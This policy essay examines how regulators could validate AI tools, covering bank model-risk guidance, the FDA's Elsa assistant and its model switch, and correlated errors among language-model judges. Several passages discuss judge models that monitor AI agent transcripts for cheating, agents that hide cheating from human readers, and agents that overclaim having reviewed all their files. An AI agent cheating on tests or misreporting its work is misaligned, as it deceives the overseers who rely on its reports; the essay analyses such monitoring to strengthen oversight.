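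In the new text, the agencies also accepted that benchmarking some models, or measuring how interpretable they are, may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. That approach would suit language models well, but the agencies excluded the tools for which it matters most.

The regulators promised that "in the near future" they would ask the public about banks' use of AI. In June the consultancy Protiviti (2026) still described this request for information as forthcoming, and it seems not to have appeared by early December. Examiners had already begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

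Some politicians want the agencies to do more. State attorneys general asked Congress in September to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

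Britain and Canada chose broader definitions of a model. The Bank of England's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, cover models whose output is qualitative, such as a written judgement. Canada's banking supervisor published a guideline in September 2025 that explicitly includes AI and takes effect in May 2027.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for US examiners to evaluate how banks use AI. The title is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general and does not refer to how capable a system is.

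The OCC's framework has sixteen components, including testing, privacy and supplier risk. Examiners may use them to decide what to look at, but banks don't have to follow them. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

Its most useful idea is to classify AI by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules and can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated language model that only helps staff with drafts. The April guidance would probably not cover that agent, because its definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no theory behind them.

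Under the OCC's framework, the old model risk principles "may be instructive" for AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks because AI changes quickly, can give different outputs for the same input and often depends on suppliers who keep updating it. The framework describes these problems well but leaves each bank to solve them.

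### A judge model under the 2011 tests

The tests in the 2011 guidance can be tried on an overseer's tool, although the guidance was not written for overseers. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 transcripts from tests of a company's AI agents. A judge model scores each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating, and staff read every transcript that scores 7 or more.

This tool might count as a model under the 2011 definition, because it produces a number. If it did the same job by writing a paragraph about each transcript, it would not count. The definition was reasonable when software mostly produced numbers, but it is a poor guide to which language models need checking.

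Several of the 2011 requirements are simple to apply:

| Requirement | How the regulator could apply it | Does it work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the model's purpose and limits | Write down the question, the kind of transcript and the uses to avoid | Yes |
| Keep an inventory with named owners | List each combination of language model, prompt and settings | Yes |
| Make cautious adjustments | Lower the threshold from 7 to 5 and have staff read more transcripts | Yes, at the cost of more reading |
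| Plan for losing the supplier | Validate a second tool in advance | Yes, at extra cost |
| Block and log changes | Lock the prompt and store an open-weight model | Only partly if a supplier hosts the language model and can change it |
| Study overrides | Count how often staff reject a high score | Only partly, because staff never see most of the low scores |

The conceptual soundness of a language model is much harder to assess. A validator of a mortgage risk model can ask why it includes the borrower's income but not age. Nobody chose the variables in a language model, because training set its weights. The company that trained it also may not reveal what data it used. With an open-weight model, the regulator has the weights but no explanation of why they have those values.

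The regulator can still validate the parts that people wrote, such as the marking scheme. If the scheme defines cheating as "breaking an explicit rule", the judge model may not flag an agent that found the answers in a file it hadn't been told to avoid. A validator can find that flaw by reading one page. This check is worth doing, but it covers only a small part of the system, so the test of conceptual soundness mostly fails.

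Sensitivity analysis needs adapting for AI tools that score transcripts. A tester can raise the unemployment rate in a model by half a point, then by a full point, but text has no equivalent scale. The regulator would have to choose some changes that should not affect the score, such as renaming the agent or rewording the prompt, and some that should, such as deleting the passage in which the agent cheats. If scores jump when the agent is renamed, the tool is faulty. Stable scores are weaker evidence that the tool works, because the next transcript may differ in a way that nobody thought to test.

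Benchmarking is easy, since a second judge model can score all 10,000 transcripts. But it is also the test most likely to mislead, because two language models may well share the same data, assumptions and methods. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to consider the combined risk from several models that share any of these.

### Outcomes without a default date

Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened, is the most important test because it can reveal errors even if nobody understands how the model works. A lender can check a credit model against later loan defaults, but no such event shows whether an AI agent cheated, so the regulator must have people read transcripts and decide.

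Say the judge model gives 200 of the 10,000 transcripts a score of 7 or more, and staff confirm cheating in 150 of them. Three quarters of the flags are correct. But staff still don't know how many cases the tool missed among the other 9,800, so they need to read a random sample of those too. If M cases remain among N unflagged transcripts, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is roughly

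(1 − n/N)^M

Suppose staff read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts and find no cheating. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives an M of about 96, so the regulator can be 95% confident only that the tool missed fewer than about 100 cases. The tool may have caught as few as 60% of all the cheating. To lower the limit to 10 missed cases, staff would have to read about 2,500 unflagged transcripts, a quarter of the work the tool was supposed to save, and find no cheating.

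This calculation also assumes that the readers are always right, but an agent may hide its cheating well enough to fool them too. The regulator can get some ground truth by telling an agent to cheat in certain runs and mixing those transcripts with the others. Instructed cheating may be easier to recognise than real cheating, so a good score on these transcripts shows only that the tool can find cheating of that kind.

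Back-testing also requires data that the developers did not use, and a regulator often can't tell what a language model was trained on. Published transcripts may be in its training data, along with the answers. Removing names and dates, as Perez-Cruz and colleagues did, may help, but new, unpublished transcripts would be better.

Outcomes analysis can therefore work for a judge model, but the regulator has to create the outcomes itself by paying people to read what the model scored. A tool that hasn't been tested this way has not met the 2011 standard, however often its scores agree with another tool's.

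### Who would challenge the judge model

A regulator can easily give a validator influence by granting the authority to stop staff from using a tool. Competence is harder to find. Validators can learn to test a judge model well, but even the people who trained the underlying language model can't fully explain why it gave a particular transcript a score of 3.

Incentives are the most serious difficulty. The 2011 guidance treated a model's developer as an important but never sufficient source of information, because developers want their models to pass. If the company that supplies the judge model also built the agents under test, it has a second reason to want a favourable result. Asking that company for development evidence and test results, as the guidance recommends, would not be enough.

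A company will also probably complain when the judge model wrongly flags its agent for cheating, but it has no reason to report cheating that the tool missed. If the regulator corrects the tool only in response to complaints, each correction will tend to make it more lenient.

An overseer short of staff may want to use a second AI system to challenge the first. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that commented on a report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body, warned that if an AI monitor shares models or data with the system it evaluates, "effective challenge is quietly dissolved". The company also warned that human reviewers can slip into routine approval. A regulator should therefore interpret its override records carefully, because staff who never reject a score may have stopped checking.

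### Whether the old discipline is enough

Patrick Harker (2026) wrote in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. He was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, when the 2011 guidance was in force. Risk.net reported in *Fed’s Brainard wary of black box AI models in consumer credit* that Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, had called the existing guidance "a good place to start" for AI.

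Sultan Meghji thinks banks should put their riskier AI tools through the validation, monitoring and change control they already have. He considers it a mistake to treat AI as a new category that needs a new committee and a new policy. He expects problems with outputs that vary, language models that the bank did not train and constant updates from suppliers. Where the existing framework falls short, he thinks the bank should record the gap and add another control to compensate.

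The exercise with the judge model mostly supports this side. The 2011 tests identify the right weaknesses, and only the one for conceptual soundness largely fails. Even there, the 2011 guidance offered more testing as a substitute when a product was opaque.

The opposing argument is that a model is validated for a particular use, and a language model has too many uses. An article in American Banker noted that the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, governed individual models with named people accountable for them, and argued that AI agents make every existing concern worse. The guidance also told banks to list any variation of a model that needed its own validation as a separate model, and for a judge model that list quickly grows long.

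Suppose the regulator asks five questions about four kinds of transcript and uses three versions of the language model in a year. That makes 60 combinations. If a person must check 500 transcripts for each combination, and each transcript takes 20 minutes, validation takes 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people.

A sensible regulator could do much better by using the same checked transcripts for all three versions and having each reader answer all five questions at once. Reading four sets of 500 transcripts, at 30 minutes per transcript, would take 1,000 hours. Staff may gradually adjust their prompts to suit the reused transcripts, and suppliers may eventually train on them. But the number of uses alone does not make validation impossible.

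The greater danger is how easily an AI tool can be put to another use. The 2011 guidance treated misuse as a main source of model risk, at a time when misuse took more effort. To make a mortgage risk model predict car loan defaults, a bank needs new data and usually a project with a budget, so its validators will probably hear about it. With an AI tool validated for detecting cheating, an official can type one sentence to make it look for deception, a use for which it hasn't been validated.

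Treating each new prompt as a new model until someone has tested it would deal with much of this. Officials would find this rule annoying, because trying new prompts is one of the best things about a language model. They could still experiment with untested prompts as long as no finding relied on the results.

Both sides may overestimate how well the old discipline worked. JPMorgan changed its risk measure after the guidance appeared, and most of the period that Plosser and Santos studied also came after it. The guidance described good validation, but it could not make banks want it.

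### AI tools inside the regulator

The 2011 guidance, its replacement and the November framework all concern banks' models. They don't require a regulator to validate the AI tools its own staff use.

The OCC has at least one such use. In a footnote to the framework, it states that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. The OCC deserves credit for disclosing this, but the footnote does not identify the human or the AI system, or explain which parts the system helped write.

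Under the OCC's approach, the risk depends on the consequences. The framework's example of lower risk is a language model that helps with an internal draft. A careful editor can catch most mistakes in the text, but a missing topic is harder to notice. This draft became a guide for examiners across the national banking system, so an omission could leave the same gap in examinations at many banks.

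## The FDA's AI assistant and the problem of changing versions

The OCC used AI to help write one document. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs and many medical devices can go on sale, has given its whole staff an AI assistant called Elsa. The FDA changed Elsa's main language model within a year of the launch, which makes Elsa a good test of the claim that regulatory models were fixed and AI tools are not.

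### From Claude to Gemini

The FDA launched Elsa on 2 June 2025. The consulting firm Deloitte developed it using Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*. The FDA announced that staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to choose sites for inspection. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, quoted a reviewer who said that two or three days' work now took six minutes.

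Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that other staff had mixed experiences. Two senior officials found that Elsa named a former commissioner as the current one, because its information ended in April 2024. But a reviewer who uploaded test reports and had Elsa compare them with international standards found that it made only two minor mistakes. Elsa probably did better there because the uploaded documents contained the answer.

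In July 2025, only seven weeks after Elsa's launch, three FDA employees told CNN that it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Makary replied that he had not heard those concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, said that some of CNN's sources had never used the current version. The spokesperson may have been right, but an outsider could not check without knowing which version had invented the studies and what had changed since.

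The FDA moved away from Claude for political reasons. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, citing concerns about its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

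The following Monday, HHS cut off its employees' direct access to Claude. Elsa still offered both Claude and Google's Gemini, but a banner on an internal FDA website said Gemini would "become the primary model going forward", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. One FDA employee told NOTUS that there was no substitute for Claude in serious scientific work.

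On 26 March a federal judge paused the order. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, then restored Claude to its own services (GSA (2026)). But Elsa seems to have stayed with Gemini, since *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni (2026)) described the change as complete in late May. The FDA does not appear to have announced an exact date for the change.

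Elsa 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026. It works with a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources, so staff no longer have to upload every document themselves. The new version also has better document search and lets staff build their own agents. The FDA announced that it runs on Google's cloud, whereas the original ran on Amazon's, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). By July the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that it was unclear who now governed AI across the agency.

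### How widely reviewers use it

In December 2025 the FDA said that more than 70% of its staff had used Elsa voluntarily. In April 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). Neither figure measures how much reviewers depend on Elsa. Both count someone who uses it to tidy meeting notes the same as someone who uses it to summarise a drug trial, and Kennedy's figure also includes other AI tools.

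The FDA's centre for medical devices was one of the two centres with the highest adoption, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA says Agentic AI is used for premarket reviews, inspections, and more*. Its director, Michelle Tarver, said in the FDA's *An Eye on CDRH* that staff used Elsa to write up meetings, find guidance documents and summarise sections of long technical standards. The same centre reviews AI-enabled devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. The FDA has not said whether reviewers use Elsa on these, but some probably do.

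The FDA applies stricter rules about versions to companies that sell such devices than it applies to Elsa. It evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If the company later needs to change the device, the FDA generally requires another submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA does not seem to have published a comparable evaluation of Elsa, either before or after the move to Gemini.

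### Why the same file can get a different result

A new language model is the most obvious cause of version drift. Gemini and Claude have different training data and weights, so their assessments of any file could differ.

The supplier can also update a language model without the user noticing. Customers can usually request either an exact version or a general name such as "latest", which the supplier can redirect to a newer version at any time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a general name and did not log which version answered in its main experiments. A separate test on the same day did log the version, which stayed the same throughout. An agency that never logs the version could not tell whether it had changed.

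The software around the language model can change too. When a reviewer asks a question, Elsa searches the FDA's documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Chew and Yang (2026) point out in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* that Deloitte had tuned the search and the standard instructions for Claude. If a new search system finds a different passage, the answer may change even if the language model doesn't. The FDA has altered Elsa often since its launch, but reviewers still know it by the same name.

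Results can also vary when nobody has changed anything. One reason is random sampling, in which a language model picks each piece of its answer partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls the amount of chance, and at zero the model always picks the most probable piece. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which judge models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature one.

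The other reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order of the additions. The difference is usually harmless, but if two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then be different. A regulator's result could therefore depend on how busy the supplier's servers were.

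### How often judge models change their verdicts

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the variation that remains after fixing a model's version and setting its temperature to zero. Four judge models compared or scored answers from ten language models, including two of the judges, and each judge repeated the work ten times. In the comparisons, the steadiest judge changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while the least steady changed up to 9.7%. Ayyagari suspects that rounding and the grouping of requests cause the variation, but did not test these causes separately.

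*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reported a higher rate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, again a fixed version at temperature zero, chose the better of two AI systems' answers to each of 500 mathematics and coding prompts. Repeating the test moved the overall score by about one point out of 100, but the result for an individual prompt (win, loss or tie) changed in 21.2% of cases. Between the first two runs, 56 results moved towards one system and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled out in the overall score.

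The stable total is enough to decide which of two AI systems is better, but it offers little reassurance to a company whose file the tool flagged, because an investigation depends on the result for that one file.

Most of the changes occurred in close cases. When GPT-4.1 had rated two answers as equal, the outcome changed on a rerun 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when it strongly preferred one of them. Simple arithmetic explains why. If a tool flags a file in a share p of its runs, the chance that two runs disagree is

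2 × p × (1 − p)

Two runs would disagree about 4% of the time on a file that the tool flags 98% of the time, and 48% of the time on a file that it flags 60% of the time. In the second case, a single rerun would have a 40% chance of clearing the company. Taking the majority of five runs doesn't help much, since the tool would still clear this file about 32% of the time. It would be more honest to report how many runs flagged the file, as Perez-Cruz and colleagues did with their bank prospectuses.

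A tool can also become more repeatable without becoming more useful. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to give only its verdict, without reasoning first, a rerun changed 5.6% of outcomes, but the model called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. A regulator that chose its tool for repeatability alone might end up with one that often avoids deciding.

Replacing the language model caused more disagreement than rerunning it. When Yorke used Gemini instead of GPT-4.1, the overall score moved by only 0.18 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed, about twice the rate between GPT-4.1's May and August runs. Someone who looked only at the overall score would have thought the two judges were interchangeable. Yorke ran Gemini only once, so the exact rate of change is uncertain. Rewriting the instructions to put accuracy first had a smaller effect. It changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more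 than reruns alone would explain.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) provides the best evidence that judge models can be stable. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had reviewed only some of its files, deciding eight times per case whether the agent had admitted this. All eight verdicts agreed in 705 cases (91.1%). In most of the others, they disagreed over the fine distinction between claiming a complete review and failing to mention the gap.

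This task resembles an overseer's work more than choosing the better of two answers does, and it has a more definite solution. A regulator that asks narrow, factual questions can therefore probably expect more stability than Yorke found. But all eight verdicts came from the same version, so the study did not measure the effect of an update.

### When a new version agrees on 98% of files

Suppose a regulator's tool reads 1,000 files and flags 20 for possible problems. The supplier releases a new version, and the regulator runs it on the same files. The two versions agree on 98% of the files, but the new version could still have flagged none of the original 20.

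Agreement on 98% of the files means disagreement on 20. Each of these is either a file that the old version flagged and the new one doesn't, or the reverse. If the new version drops d of the old flags, it must add 20 − d new ones, so the number it flags is

20 − d + (20 − d) = 40 − 2d

All of these outcomes are possible:

| Old flags dropped | New flags added | Files flagged by the new version | Files flagged by both |
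| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

In the first row, the new version finds nothing. A program that always answered "no problem" would also agree with the old version on 98% of the files. In the third row, the number of flags stays at 20, so a monthly report would look normal, but half of the flagged files are different.

The agreement rate is misleading because almost all the files are ones that neither version flags. Even a 1% limit on disagreement, the figure Florida applies to changes in a hurricane model's expected losses, would let a new version drop half of the 20 flags. The regulator should instead count how many of the old version's flags the new version keeps.

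The regulator should also find out which version was right. Staff can do this easily by reading all 20 files on which the versions disagree. If the new version dropped 15 false alarms and found five real problems, the regulator should welcome the change. But reading those 20 files wouldn't reveal any problem that both versions missed.

### Records for a rerun or a court case

When someone challenges an FDA decision in court, the agency normally compiles an administrative record of the material behind the decision. Jason Conaty, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told BioSpace that if AI played a part, it might be impossible to know how the agency had decided. Chew and Yang warn that the record could also contain inconsistent analyses if Elsa used Claude for one part of a review and Gemini for another. They advise companies to ask the FDA for notice if the language model changes during a review.

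An agency that wants to defend or rerun a finding needs to keep at least these records:

| What to keep | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| The exact version of the language model, and its files if it is an open-weight model | Without it, a rerun tests a different tool |
| The full prompt, including standard instructions that staff don't see | A flaw in the question may explain the answer |
| The documents as they stood that day, and the passages the search found | A challenger can check whether the tool missed something |
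| The temperature and other settings, the surrounding software and the date | These also affect the result |
| Every output, including those that staff threw away | A challenger can see whether an official picked the most convenient one |
| What staff checked, changed or rejected | The record then contains more than a general promise that staff stay responsible |
| Test results for that version on similar files | They give some idea of how often it is wrong |

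Discarded outputs matter a lot, though agencies may be tempted to leave them out of the record. If a tool wrongly flags a file with no problems in one run out of ten, an official who runs it five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one flag. A record that contains only a flagged run would look like solid evidence.

Most of these records are text, so they are cheap to store. Yorke published the code and the raw output of every run, and recorded the exact versions of the prompts and software. An agency could do the same internally, though it would have to protect companies' trade secrets.

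A court may not need a rerun. If Elsa flags a missing safety test and a reviewer confirms that the company's application lacks it, the FDA can defend the finding without mentioning Elsa. The records matter more when the tool's judgement is the evidence, for example when an agency inspects a factory because the tool ranked it as high-risk. They also matter when the tool flags nothing, because there may be no human analysis of the file to rely on.

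### After a supplier retires a model

Even with good records, users can't rerun a language model that the supplier no longer offers. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini but couldn't, because the older one disappeared from Google's platform during the study.

An agency in this position can still read its saved outputs and run the new version on the old files. But it can't rerun the original analysis or test the old version on new cases, so it can no longer measure that version's error rate if it hasn't already. The company can't test the old version for bias by removing its name from the file and checking whether the file is still flagged.

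Users can lose access to a model suddenly. When HHS disabled Claude, thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, and some lost their work, an official told The Hill (*‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo*, 2026). In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and the company took both down for all users, Newsday reported. Anthropic began restoring access weeks later.

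The replacement may also be less up to date. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, so the chatbot had information only up to May 2024, according to TechRadar.

An open-weight model avoids most of this problem because the agency can keep the files for as long as a finding might be open to challenge. The agency would also need to keep the surrounding software and suitable computers, and rounding could still cause small differences in the output. An agency that prefers a hosted model could ask the supplier for notice before a version is retired, and run the old and new versions side by side until then.

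Without the old version, the agency's last resort is to have people reread the files, which works only if they can still analyse the evidence themselves. Athni worries that reviewers who rely on AI for this will gradually lose the skill.

The older regulatory models could also change, as when JPMorgan adopted a new risk measure, but the bank decided when to make that change. The FDA had to replace Elsa's main language model because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had nothing to do with drugs or medical devices.

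### Human reviewers are inconsistent too

Defenders of AI tools can reply that human reviewers don't always agree either. Experts in general clearly don't. The American banks in Plosser and Santos's study gave very different default estimates for the same loans. Yorke's experiment drew on studies in which several teams of researchers analyse the same data. In a well-known 2018 example, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

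This evidence concerns differences between people, so the closest comparison is replacing one language model with another. It does not measure how often a single reviewer would reach a different conclusion about the same file a month later, and it does not come from drug or device reviews.

The reply is still a good one to anyone who would reject an AI tool because its results aren't perfectly repeatable. A tool that changes 3% of its results may well be more consistent than the people it assists. It is also much easier to test, because a language model can be run on the same file a hundred times with no memory of its earlier answers, whereas a reviewer would probably remember theirs.

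A new version of Elsa may affect every reviewer who relies on it, starting on the same day. If it is more likely to miss a certain safety problem, colleagues who use Elsa to check each other's work could all miss that problem. By contrast, when one reviewer becomes more lenient, the change affects only that reviewer's files, and a colleague may notice.

Adam Rodman, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told BioSpace that the FDA should systematically compare the tool's decisions with those of people. The agency could start with applications it has already decided, and have Elsa and reviewers new to those applications each assess them twice. Repeating Elsa's part of the test before each new version would take little extra work, since the human answers would already exist.

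## Language models that grade other language models

Reviewers who all rely on Elsa may miss the same problem. A similar risk arises when one language model checks another, even if competing companies built the two models. AI developers and testers use such checks constantly.

### How a judge model works

A tester gives the judge model a prompt that contains a question, an answer from the AI system under test and instructions for marking it. The judge model produces a verdict, such as "correct", or a score. Sometimes the prompt also includes a reference answer, so the judge mostly has to compare two texts. Without one, it relies on what it learned in training. If it had learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it would accept "Sydney" and reject "Canberra".

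Overseers often have no answer key, for example when they search an agent's transcript for cheating. They can add a second judge model, but this helps only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

### Why models from different companies make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of language models on multiple-choice tests. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% that random guessing would give. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

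Pairs of models from the same company shared more wrong answers than other pairs did, but only by about two percentage points in the first dataset and seven in the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of those cases. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so an overseer could easily have picked them as independent checks.

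One reason is probably that AI companies train on much of the same text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public information from the internet and "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. Anthropic doesn't say whose models these were, and they may have been its own. But a company that trains on a competitor's output could copy the competitor's mistakes too.

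Companies also use similar training methods. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and a different internal design did not seem enough to prevent it.

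Researchers can't yet separate these causes well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and a reluctance to give top grades among the possible reasons, but its data could not distinguish between them.

### Inflated scores for weak and similar systems

Kim and colleagues also tried a simple form of judging, in which one model's answers served as the answer key for all the others. This distorts scores in two ways. A system gets undeserved credit when it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, and loses credit when it is right and the judge is wrong:

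judged score − true score = (share of questions with the same wrong answer) − (share where only the system is right)

Here is an invented example with 100 questions, of which the judge answers 80 correctly. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time:

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions the system gets right | 50 | 90 |
| Both right | 47 | 78 |
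| Only the system right | 3 | 12 |
| Same wrong answer | about 10 | about 5 |
| Score from the judge | 57 | 83 |

The true gap between the systems is 40 points, but the judge's scores show a gap of 26. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same design, and underrated more accurate ones.

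An overseer who tests a new AI system with last year's judge model may therefore underestimate the new system's abilities. That would be a serious mistake in a test for dangerous skills, because the system would look safer than it is.

Goel and colleagues also tested judge models the way they are really used, reading an answer instead of matching it against their own. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once without options. Nine judge models then marked the open-ended answers as right or wrong from their own knowledge. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to measure how much more often each model and judge gave the same answers than their accuracy would predict.

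Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, since weak models tend to differ from a capable judge. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

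Some public rankings leave out the judge model to avoid bias. These results suggest that this isn't enough, because a similar model from another company can also get inflated scores. However, Goel and colleagues showed only a correlation. To prove that similarity raises a judge's scores, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which is an unsolved problem.

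### When two models accept the same false claim

An overseer with two judge models will usually investigate when they disagree and move on when they agree, so false agreement goes unnoticed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often that happens:

FA = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

FA is the rate of false agreement. The error rates p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

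Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | about 2.2% |
| 0.36 | about 2.9% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% |

The two models can't both accept more than 5% of false claims, because the second model accepts only 5% on its own. Of every 1,000 false claims, the first model alone would accept 100. Adding a second model with independent errors would reduce this to 5, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, about 29 would still get through. The second check is worth having, but almost six times as many false claims would get through as an overseer who assumed independence would expect.

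### A judge from another company

A common remedy is to choose a judge from a different company than the system being tested. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommended reserving one family of models (related models from one developer, such as Meta's Llama models) for judging, but warned that overlapping training data might let the bias persist.

Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this remedy helps. They gave 15 open-weight models from five families the same claims to judge, from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews. They recorded each model's yes-or-no output and also used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They had 498 combinations of two models and a dataset.

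Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, as in the table above, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The remedy did so little partly because the probes were often wrong. When two checkers each make many errors, some overlap by chance, and this accounted for about half of the false agreement. Two of the families also had only one model each, and those models happened to be less accurate than average. When the researchers excluded them, pairs from different families did no worse than pairs from the same family with either type of probe, but the gain was still at most about one percentage point. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered much more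 than whether they came from the same developer.

Other experiments also suggest that the company behind a model is a poor predictor of whether its errors are independent of another model's. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model from Alibaba shared more errors with Google's Gemma than with a smaller Qwen model. Second checkers helped most when their errors overlapped least with the first checker's. Replacing the original judge's verdicts with those of the least similar team of checkers improved accuracy by 10 points, compared with 3 points for the most similar team.

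Using the same model twice is worse than using two different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested two judges built from one base model and trained the same way except for the random starting point. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Diversity therefore helps, but choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee it.

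Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven companies classify pairs of sentences, for example as contradictory or not. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth, where r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

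Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2, independent votes. A panel of any size with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

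Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most people isn't always mistaken. But the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with clearer answers.

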